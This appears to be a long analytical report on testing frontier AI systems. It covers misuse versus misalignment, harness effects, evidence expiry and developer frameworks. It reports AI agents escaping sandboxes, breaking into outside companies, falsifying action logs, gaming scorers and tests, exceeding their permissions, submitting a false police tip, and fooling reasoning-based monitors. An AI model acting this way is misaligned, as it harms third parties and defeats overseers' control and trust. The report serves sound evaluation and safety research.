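OpenAI and the outside investigators agree on the main events but not on the motive. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, since many already had their flags or had concluded that their tasks were impossible. The difference matters for prevention because a company that expects agents to steal answers will hide the answers, which does little to stop agents that are trying to manipulate the grading.

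They also give different figures for impossible tasks. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw, well above the 22% of tasks that no model had solved at OpenAI. Both figures could be right, because models may have passed some of the impossible tasks by cheating.

The accounts of tampering are harder to reconcile. OpenAI writes that it observed attempts to falsify records of the agents' actions, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two statements may refer to different records. The falsified entries Wijk and colleagues found were all small, obvious trials, and the reasoning they read was about fooling the automated scorer rather than people.

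OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that needed impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents together. That combination may well have been rare, but OpenAI found in its own review that the separate behaviours were not new. Cheating and attempts to get around the environment's limits had both increased over the training runs that produced the main model. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the underlying machine and changed the time there. It was rewarded for this, which made similar behaviour more likely.

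Wijk and colleagues couldn't assess how the behaviour had developed, because the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded earlier training. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its response, and the later attacks on its own systems. They didn't examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They spent six days at OpenAI and couldn't run the main model themselves. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public, but the investigators say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

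Wijk and colleagues needed that access because they had roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did most of the reading. The researchers caught these AI readers making mistakes and often adopting the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. The researchers didn't catch them lying, but aren't confident they would have noticed. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the account of motives, because identifying motives requires interpreting the agents' reasoning.

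### A model that OpenAI never meant to release

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and good at working with other agents. A small number of staff used it, and OpenAI never intended to release it. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, but these agents ran without the product's classifiers.

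Rules that cover only deployed products would therefore have required a test of Sol with its product safeguards in place, but no test of the main model. OpenAI has since found that its production harness and system prompt greatly reduce the tendency to attack outside systems, so the public product could have passed a properly run test while the research model was breaking into another company.

The July attack was one of several such incidents. On July 19, agents running on another unreleased OpenAI model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator control of the software store, then reached parts of OpenAI's cloud systems. On July 30, Anthropic announced that its own models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cyber tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that one of these models was also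 an internal research model.

If internal use counts as deployment, the deployed system in July consisted of the model, the test harness, a very large reasoning budget, the shared store and thousands of other agents. OpenAI would have had to test that whole system before using it to test anything else.

### Cheating and the capability score

AISI has found milder versions of this behaviour in its own cyber tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI examined in 2026 tried to cheat some of the time without being prompted to. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or against its rules, and the model takes it to reach a goal by a shortcut that the task shouldn't permit. AISI doesn't use the word to imply that the model intends to deceive anyone, which avoids the loaded language that Summerfield and colleagues criticised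 in research on scheming.

Common forms of cheating included searching the internet for solutions, attacking computers that weren't the target, and probing the test software to see if it would leak the answer. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less than others. AISI infers that a developer's training techniques strongly influence cheating.

AISI looked for the cheating by having a language model read the full record of each run and label any suspicious actions. Staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much cheating it missed by comparing its output with examples people had found. Because the monitor misses some cheating, AISI treats the measured rates as minimums. Staff also review transcripts by hand for the capability results AISI publishes.

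Simpler ways of detecting cheating worked badly. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything prohibited, the models didn't reliably admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either, though in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

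Cheating makes a capability score hard to interpret. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, and a reviewer finds it cheated on 10 of them. Counting every pass gives 60%, which is too high if the score is meant to measure a particular skill. Counting the 10 as failures gives 50%, which may be too low, because the model might have solved some of them honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Leaving them out gives 50 out of 90, or 56%, but models may be more likely to cheat on the hardest tasks, and dropping those would inflate the score. The reviewer can report the range, but only after reading the transcripts. AISI notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

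A score can also miss abilities that the test's designers didn't think to measure. ExploitGym records whether an agent produced a flag. It gives no credit for breaking into a real company along the way, though that is much stronger evidence of hacking ability than most of the tasks could provide. The score is also meant to describe agents working alone, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents on the board achieved things that even a very long-running single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have. An evaluator who looked only at the ExploitGym results could therefore overestimate how well a model does the set tasks and underestimate how dangerous it is.

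AISI's own tests have also affected outside systems. In one, a mistake in the set-up made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside internet service and used it to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure, which set off a security alert but did no damage. In another, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the company's Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, some of which affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as it normally did for cyber tests at the time. It has since stopped doing this.

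### Unintended actions on real websites

The incidents so far happened while evaluators were asking models to hack. A supporter of the tool framing could reasonably object that a model with instructions to attack one thing and attacks another is a special case. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes less dramatic cases from a wider range of work. Anthropic sorts them into four groups:

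- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on the model's tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic informed each agency and briefed the White House. The company says the cases had minimal effects and were much less serious than the break-ins it had reported earlier. It has not named the organisations, partly because they asked it not to, so outsiders can't easily check this assessment.

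The best-documented case involved the Philadelphia police. On July 18, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it used the tip form to report seeing someone who matched "the description", although the site did not describe the killer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, so nobody investigated it. The police still criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*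 (2026).

A misuse test would probably miss this fault, because no attacker was involved and the model needed no special skill or forbidden knowledge to fill in a form. A red team checking whether the model assists with crime might well find that it refuses to write a false witness statement when someone openly asks for one. To find the fault, an evaluator would have had to give the model a harmless errand on a realistic copy of the web and record what it submitted.

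### Two readings of the evidence

Supporters of the tool framing can explain all this without calling an AI system a threat actor. OpenAI's sandbox leaked, and OpenAI restarted the tests after finding that agents had taken over part of the sandbox. It gave agents impossible tasks, trained the main model to keep trying, and sometimes rewarded it for going out of bounds. Anthropic gave a model a list of prohibitions that left out tip forms. In each case, an avoidable human mistake led a machine to do something harmful. This is close to Kapoor and Narayanan's view.

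Anthropic at first interpreted break-ins by its own models this way. It had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. Anthropic still thinks none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been properly isolated. It also acknowledges that none of the prompts specified which systems the models were allowed to attack.

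This reading rightly holds OpenAI and Anthropic responsible for tests they chose to run. But faults in a sandbox explain how the agents could attack an outside system, not why they did. In September, after a closer investigation, Anthropic revised its view and now attributes the break-ins partly to recklessness and to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way allows it to continue. It also said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what its models believed based only on what they wrote.

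In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic then restarted the model from points during the attack and varied the evidence that it was on the real internet. As that evidence became clearer, Mythos 5 admitted more often that it might do real harm, but it generally continued and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had attacked a company that it correctly identified as real. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

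Anthropic also built a simulated version of the scenario and ran several models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The faults in the environment were the same for all three, so the difference must come from the models. The newer models always correctly stated first that they were in a simulation, so the 30% may not carry over to the real world. Even so, the comparison is good evidence for the modest version of the actor framing, which makes no claim about minds.

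The evidence is much weaker for the bolder claim that AI systems develop goals of their own. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, and OpenAI's agents, despite their organisation, were trying to pass a test. They did acquire login details, administrator rights and internet access, much as the argument from convergent instrumental goals predicts. That argument also predicts that systems will try to keep running, yet some agents agreed to experiments likely to end their own runs. They may have had little to lose, since several had concluded that the scorer would fail them anyway.

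The two readings are compatible because they mostly concern different questions. Investigators can hold a laboratory responsible for a virus that escapes and still need to know how contagious the virus is. Likewise, a company needs to know how often each model tries to escape its sandbox to decide how strong the sandbox should be.

### Tests that both readings support

Whether AI is seen as a tool or as an actor, there is good reason to test the sandbox before putting a capable model inside it. OpenAI now plans to use its own models to search its research environments for weaknesses. This is ordinary security work if AI is a tool, but if AI is an actor, it measures how well the environment would contain the model being tested.

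They also support checking whether tasks can be solved. Evaluators should repair or remove accidentally impossible tasks from capability tests, where they waste effort and encourage cheating. A separate propensity test can then include impossible tasks deliberately, in an environment from which the model cannot reach real systems. Anthropic has added a hacking exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests. Its earlier tests had not detected misalignment this severe, and it admits that they had never combined an impossible task with conflicting cues about whether the environment was real.

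Evaluators should also monitor agents during a test and be able to stop it. OpenAI says the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches unintended actions.

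Monitors need testing too. When Anthropic ran several on records of its earlier incidents, some that relied on the model's written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 attack. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and these monitors treated that as true. The new monitors that block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably.

Both readings support testing models that a company will use only internally. OpenAI now plans to run alignment evaluations at every stage of a model's life, including on models it will never release, and to set thresholds for intervening during training. The tendencies behind the July attack had grown during training, so a test then might have found them before anyone ran the model on ExploitGym.

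## What testing the model alone misses about the system in use

After the July break-in, OpenAI built a test of how often a model working on ExploitGym tries to compromise computers outside its task. OpenAI normally tests research models with lighter, generic prompts. In preliminary experiments, running the model in a production harness with the production system prompt could cut the rate to less than 1% of what it was with those generic prompts. This change doesn't involve retraining, so the propensity depends on the configuration. An evaluator who tests one configuration could misjudge the rate in another by a factor of a hundred.

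### What the hundredfold drop covers

OpenAI mentions ChatGPT's harness in one part of its report and the harness for Codex, its coding agent, in another. It may have run two experiments or described a single experiment loosely, so it isn't clear which product the figure applies to.

OpenAI doesn't give the baseline rate either, so readers can't tell how rare the behaviour became. One percent of a 20% baseline would be 0.2%, or 40 runs in 20,000, while 1% of a 1% baseline would be 2 runs in 20,000. Even 2 runs could matter, because in July one agent found working logins and passed them to the others.

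Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, caution that the result is specific to this evaluation and not a general safety multiplier. An evaluator therefore can't divide a model's PropensityBench score by 100 to get a score for the product.

The harness and the prompt also changed together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Codex's system prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds, and part of the drop may come from the model following that instruction, which it lacked before. The instruction is useful and easy to add, but a company that builds its own product on the model may write a different prompt.

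The result gives little reassurance about internal use without the production safeguards, which is how the agents ran in July. OpenAI can't simply turn on all of those safeguards for such tests, because its production filters would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe.

The experiment suggests a precaution for internal use, which is to tell agents to leave other people's computers alone. This need not spoil a test of whether an agent can break into the assigned one. OpenAI also ran records of the July attack through its "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks actions that need elevated permissions. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. But the agents in those records weren't trying to get past it, and agents that knew about it might have behaved differently.

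### Indexing a claim to its configuration

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, state the general point as a formula:

> B = f(M, S, C)

B is the behaviour of the deployed system and M is the model's weights. S is the scaffolding, which covers the prompt, memory, tools and interface. C is the context, including who uses the system, what they use it for, and who oversees it.

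Two hypothetical clinics use the same model. One passes each question straight to the model, while the other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. When somebody asks about a drug interaction, the first system answers at once and the second asks for the missing facts. Testing the model alone could not reveal this difference.

In an audit by Vishwarupe and colleagues, trained coders scored 16 benchmarks on eight features of how people and AI systems work together. None measured whether an answer helps the user check it, and only one gave even partial credit for letting the user steer how the model works. They drew the features from research on human–computer interaction and accept that a list built around reward hacking would have produced a different audit. The sample includes τ-bench, which tests agents that use tools and have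 to follow a policy, but most of the 16 score written answers, so the audit is better evidence about tests of chatbots than about tests of agents.

Their experiment is more informative. They gave three models the same medical, legal and technical questions under four system prompts. Two coders, who didn't know which prompt had produced which transcript, rated how well each answer helped the user check it, on a scale from 0 to 2. Each figure in the table is the average score of 12 transcripts in which the question left out something important.

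| Model | Plain chatbot | Ask for missing facts first | Propose a plan first | Help the user check the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The last prompt raised Claude's score to the top of the scale and did not change GPT-4o's. Llama did best with no special prompt, although its differences narrowly missed statistical significance. The samples are small, and helping a user check an answer is very different from not breaking into other people's computers. Still, the results suggest that when a company puts a new model into an old product, a prompt that made the previous model safer may do nothing for the new one.

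Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that researchers state which configuration each claim applies to. "Model M is aligned" would become "model M, under scaffold S in context C, scores X on dimensions D". Their reporting template has six rows: the level of the claim, the evidence about the model, the evidence about interactions, the scaffolding, the context, and the configurations the claim covers. Researchers may write "not measured" in a row, which at least shows readers what evidence is missing.

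Vishwarupe and colleagues seem wrong to say that evidence from a lower level, such as a model's answers to fixed questions, gives an upper bound for claims about a higher level, such as the deployed system. Their own experiment suggests otherwise, because Claude scored 0.42 as a plain chatbot and 2.00 with the right prompt. OpenAI's result also shows a system behaving much better than a test with a bare prompt would suggest. A result at one level doesn't limit the result at another in either direction.

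A more practical objection is that buyers and regulators need to compare models, which is hard if each model is tested in a different scaffold. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest testing every model in the same fixed set of scaffolds. This would help, but it could favour some models over others because, as Gertler and colleagues note, developers train models with particular harnesses.

### Unsafe actions on ordinary requests

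*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in something closer to a workplace. The agents had a real command line, file system and web browser, local copies of office websites, and simulated colleagues to talk to. Seven models attempted 356 tasks, all in the same open-source harness. When an agent reached the risky step of a task, it acted unsafely 49% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4 and 73% with o3-mini. The other models fell in between.

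The unsafe rate was not much lower when neither the user nor anyone else involved meant harm, ranging from 50% to 86%. In one case, GPT-4o wrote a secret access key directly into a program's code, where other people could read it, because that was the easiest way to finish the task.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 acted unsafely in 85.7% of the tasks with harmless requests, the worst rate of the seven models. An evaluator who tested only for misuse would still have recommended it, because it acted unsafely in only 30% of the tasks where the user was openly malicious, one of the best results in the study.

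The agents got stuck before the risky step in 35–49% of tasks, and the unsafe rates exclude those tasks. For example, o3-mini acted unsafely in 73% of the remaining tasks, which is about 41% of all tasks. A later model with the same propensity that never got stuck would act unsafely in 73% of all tasks, so an improvement in capability alone could make the product more dangerous.

The rates also depend on which runs the automated judge, a language model, labels unsafe. In a sample of 100 GPT-4o runs, the judge labelled 36% unsafe, while human reviewers labelled 72% unsafe. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore treat their published rates as lower bounds.

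Newer models have replaced these seven, and some recent figures are lower. In *AURA-Eval* (September 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in 16.9% of cases, and open-weight models did so in 36.5–52.0%.

We can't tell from these numbers how much safer agents have become since 2025, because the tests use different tasks and definitions. Other recent results are much worse. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) gave harmless instructions to agents that operate a computer for users. One system, which used Claude 4.5 Sonnet in both of its roles, had harmful outcomes in 93.1% of cases on one group of tasks and 87.9% on another. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) found that newer versions were safer in some model families, but the size of the improvement varied.

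*AURA-Eval* also found that the leading models acted unsafely in 5.4–7.4% of cases where the agent could do what was asked safely, and in 26.8–40.0% of cases where it couldn't. The gap appeared in all 20 models tested. PropensityBench and the July incident both involved tasks with no permitted solution, and this seems to matter in less dramatic work too. Whether a safe route exists often depends on the people who build the system. For example, they can give an agent a way to report that it is stuck, then test whether the agent uses it.

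### How much the harness matters

The evidence on whether harnesses make models less safe is mixed. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared bare models with the same models inside harnesses built for scientific work. An automated attack that keeps adapting its harmful request succeeded 2% of the time against GPT-5.5 alone and 38–60% of the time when the model was in a harness. In other conditions, some harnesses made no difference or reduced harmful compliance.

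*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks based on real requests, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. It found that success depended more on the model than on the harness, and that the harness had little effect on safety. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) also found large differences between models in the same harness. Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol both passed 97.2% of the ordinary coding tasks, but the success rates of attacks against them differed by 39.3 percentage points. It also found that the harness mattered more for stronger models than for weaker ones.

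These findings are probably compatible, because they come from different comparisons. *ShellBench* compared five harnesses on everyday errands, all of them finished, general-purpose products with their default tools. The study of scientific agents compared a bare model with a specialised system under attack, and OpenAI compared a research set-up with a product whose prompt set limits. The harness may hardly matter to somebody choosing between similar assistants, but a laboratory that moves a model from research into a product, or the other way, has much more reason to test again.

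Averages can also hide unusual combinations of model and harness. In *ShellBench*, GPT-6 Astra completed 65.3% of attempts in one harness and 55.4% in another, although the two harnesses' average scores differed by less than three points. These are success rates, so an evaluator would have to test the model and harness together to find out whether safety varies in the same way.

Model tests are still useful for screening. If one model does much worse than another in the same test harness, a buyer has good reason to avoid it, but its score isn't an estimate of how often the finished product will misbehave.

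### One model in three configurations

An invented example shows which conclusions each kind of test can support. A company sells an agent that repairs software. Evaluators give the agent jobs it can't finish with its own access, leave an administrator's password where it will find it, and count how often it uses the password. They run the test 400 times in each of three configurations.

| Configuration (invented) | Runs in which the agent tries the password | Runs in which it gets in | Claim the result supports |
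|---|---|---|---|
| Research harness, generic prompt, no checks | 40 (10%) | 40 (10%) | In research use, the agent will break in during about one in ten jobs of this kind. |
| Product harness, with a prompt that forbids using other people's logins | 4 (1%) | 4 (1%) | In the product as shipped, the agent will break in during about 1% of such jobs. |
| The same product, with a server that rejects unapproved logins | 4 (1%) | 0 | With the server running, the agent probably gets in during fewer than 0.75% of such jobs. |

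No row supports calling the model safe or unsafe. An evaluator who tests the model alone could correctly report 10%, while one who tests the whole product could correctly report zero.

The company's own researchers need the 10% figure, because they work without the product's protections. The 1% figure applies to customers who keep the company's prompt. It is based on only four cases, so the true rate could be from about 0.3% to 2.5%. For customers who rewrite the prompt, the rate may be closer to the one in the first row.

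The agent never got in during the 400 runs, partly because the server stopped it, but there is little evidence that the server is reliable. The agent tried the password in only four runs, so the server was tested only four times. A server that let through half of all attempts would still stop four in a row about 6% of the time. If a new version of the model tried the password in 10% of jobs, such a server would let it in during 5% of all jobs.

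Evaluators can fix this by testing the server directly. They can have the agent or a simple script try the password a few hundred times, then count how many attempts the server rejects. This gives strong evidence about the safeguard without waiting for the model to misbehave.

### When the evidence expires

The claims in the table hold only while the configuration stays the same. Gertler and colleagues point out that harnesses change between releases, and even during a run if an agent can edit its own tools and settings. They describe an agent that edits a test to accept unfinished work, gives a new tool permission to change files, and then turns off the approval step for that tool. Each change might look minor, but together they leave the agent with more power and fewer checks, so a safety result from earlier the same day might no longer describe the system.

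Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes rules for deciding when a result is out of date. The evaluator records the exact configuration tested, the date of the evidence, a date for review and, if needed, a final expiry date. The record also lists the parts of the system on which the result depends, and how strongly. When one of those parts changes, the evaluator looks up the consequence:

| How much the result depends on the changed part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
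|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means the company can't use the evidence for new decisions until it repeats the test, and can rely on it for existing permission to operate only until a set deadline. "Invalid" means the evidence no longer supports the claim, which becomes unresolved again. Permission to operate can't outlast the final expiry date of any evidence it depends on.

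Srivastava illustrates the method with an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. The company wants to know whether a server will block refunds above the agent's limit, and decides in advance that it needs 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 10%. In 25 forced attempts, no excessive refund goes through, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 13.7%, so the claim remains unresolved. The company adds an independent check on the server, and separate testers make 60 attempts. None goes through, which lowers the upper bound on the failure rate to 6.0% and is enough for a small trial. A correction to the system prompt would not affect this evidence, but a major change of model would invalidate it.

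The scheme is sensible because it saves a company from repeating every test after every change. But it assumes that small changes have small effects, which isn't reliably true of language models. In PropensityBench, giving harmful tools milder names raised o4-mini's score almost fourfold. A developer could easily classify a new tool name as a patch, and under the default table even a critical result would then need only a review. Srivastava also leaves each organisation to set its own limit on how many small changes can accumulate. The rules are proposals, and Srivastava says that none of the method's components has been empirically validated.

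Evidence can also go out of date even when the company has changed nothing. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, note that users change their behaviour in response to a system and find unexpected uses for it. They argue for continuous audits that estimate the risk of a system breaking specified rules. In the invented software company, the agent might start with small repairs and a year later be getting jobs that it often can't finish. If it got ten times as many impossible jobs, the number of break-ins would rise tenfold even if the rate per impossible job stayed at 1%.

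### Safeguards that hide a worsening model

When a safeguard works well, testing only the finished system can fail to show that the model has become worse. Suppose the server in the example stops 99% of attempts, and a new model tries the password in 10% of jobs instead of 1%. Break-ins rise from 1 in 10,000 of these jobs to 1 in 1,000, but a test of 400 runs would most likely show none with either model. The company might find out only when a customer turns off the server check, or when its own staff use the new model without it.

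OpenAI's review of its training records shows how a model can get worse without an obvious warning. During one training run that contributed to the main model in the July attack, the overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly level, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those sharing data the agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. If a filter had blocked all the messages, somebody who looked only at the outcome would have missed the increase.

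A company can catch this by recording both the attempts its safeguards block and the harm that gets through. It should also run each new model in the same bare configuration as the last one, which makes changes in the model's own tendencies easier to see. Srivastava's rules classify how serious a possible harm is as if no safeguards existed, so a company can't use a good record of blocked attempts as a reason to stop testing for that harm.

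## How developers, institutes and regulators combine the two

A developer that has tested a model for both misuse and misalignment still has to decide how to respond to the results. It might delay the release, add a filter, restrict its own staff's use of the model, or publish the finding and proceed as planned. Government institutes, outside evaluators and regulators try to influence that decision, usually with less information than the developer has. Their arrangements differ in what they test (the bare model, the finished product or the developer's internal use of AI), whether they look for misuse or the model's own tendencies, and what has to happen after a bad result.

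### Developers' frameworks

Many leading developers have a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which severe risks they test for and what they will do if they find them. The first appeared in September 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one, four more joined later, and twelve companies have now published one.

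The frameworks mostly rely on thresholds. A developer tests a model for dangerous misuse capabilities, such as whether it can help a novice make a biological weapon. If it can, the developer has to add safeguards before releasing it. The frameworks can also use propensities, either as a separate threshold or as evidence that the safeguards are good enough.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework uses propensity tests as evidence about safeguards. Its thresholds cover biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. A model that reaches the High level needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The framework lists safeguards against malicious users separately from safeguards against a misaligned model, and puts evidence that a model reliably follows instructions on the misalignment list. So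 a model that often breaks out of its sandbox doesn't cross a threshold for that reason alone. OpenAI's plan, made after the July break-in, to run alignment evaluations throughout training would fill part of this gap.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has thresholds for misalignment, though the company called its approach to them exploratory. These are also capability thresholds, based on whether a model has enough stealth and situational awareness to undermine human control if nobody adds further protections. Starting with capability makes sense because if a model can't yet get around its monitors, the developer can tolerate some uncertainty about whether it would try. But the developer then has to notice when the model gains that ability, and a model can hide it by underperforming on purpose.

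Anthropic has recently gone further in treating misalignment as a separate threat. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy had so far come into force mainly because of human misuse. They produced the report as practice for obligations that might apply later, and judged the risk from misaligned models very low but not negligible.

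By August 2026 this was no longer the practice. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a full threat model for misalignment, alongside others for automated research and for chemical and biological weapons. The company now rates the misalignment risk "low", up from "very low" in the previous edition, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the report. Its assessment of chemical and biological weapons risk also worsened, because Anthropic had discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. Tests of the model alone could not have revealed that gap, because the fault was in a safeguard around the model.

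### Anthropic's case that misalignment risk is low

Anthropic's argument has eight claims, six of which combine capability, propensity and safeguards:

- The models in question, chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic calls "Model 2", are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about would do little harm. Severe misalignment that it hasn't discovered is very unlikely to be pervasive, and the expected harm from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low.
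- If a model did attempt something catastrophic, monitoring and other controls would be likely to stop it, or "somewhat likely" if the misalignment were both undiscovered and pervasive.

The other two claims are that Anthropic has considered the right threats, and that there is little risk of someone deliberately engineering a misaligned model. Engineered misalignment falls partly under each framing. The threat actor is human, as the tool framing requires, but the harm would come from a model acting on tendencies its users don't know about. An evaluator would need propensity tests to find it.

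Anthropic bases its view that undiscovered, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately adversarial training processes, its review of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Individually, these four reasons make such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support the stronger conclusion, but only if they don't share a weakness. A model that recognises tests could undermine both the alignment tests and the experience with earlier models, because Anthropic also relied on tests to judge those models. The company lists among the limitations of its argument that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

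Anthropic also makes separate arguments about internal and external use, and considers a catastrophe less likely from external use than from internal use. Evaluators who followed advice to concentrate on the finished product would therefore give less attention to internal use, where Anthropic itself sees more danger.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October. They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public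 version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and did neither. METR made minor changes in response to the company's comments but did not change its conclusions.

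Their reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement. A developer may be able to keep relying on good alignment or strong monitoring as models improve, but it will lose any protection that depends on the models being too weak. Two weeks after the review, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. A "low" rating that rests on weak capabilities should therefore be valid only for a short time.

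### What a bad result obliges a developer to do

It isn't clear what Anthropic would have to do if its next report rated the misalignment risk "high". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. One is that the third version of the Responsible Scaling Policy abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't show that the risk is acceptable. Another is that Anthropic has added a weaker "frontier compliance framework", which contains no binding provisions on internal deployment.

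Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends both changes as necessary for flexibility. He has a point, since a company writing its rules in 2023 would probably not have anticipated hundreds of agents conspiring over a software store. He also lists costly safety measures that Anthropic took voluntarily, such as its strict biological safeguards. But flexibility makes a framework less useful to outsiders, who can't tell in advance which results would stop a release and which would only change the wording of a report.

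The companies have kept similar discretion over outside testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes their policies. Anthropic's policy provides for capability and alignment evaluations by external parties "as appropriate", Google DeepMind uses the same phrase for external evaluations, and OpenAI will work with third parties "when available and feasible".

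OpenAI seems to have used outside testers widely. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the best overall grade but put OpenAI first for risk assessment, because it had a broader set of evaluations and worked with a variety of external testers. Those evaluations didn't prevent OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face in July, the month the index came out, in an incident that began inside one of the tests.

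### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute studies both kinds of risk. Its 2025 research agenda had separate lines of work on cyber misuse, chemistry and biology, autonomous systems, safeguards, and controlling misaligned AI. This year it has tested how well models can hack a simulated network with the safeguards off, and counted how often models cheat.

AISI has no power to act on what it finds. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AISI, October 2026) says that risks now emerge earlier, during development. In it, AISI said it wasn't seeking to mandate requirements and would instead work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards. For now, its results take effect through the developers' own rules. For example, AISI said that its network test supported OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for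 cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework, not British law, attaches consequences to that rating.

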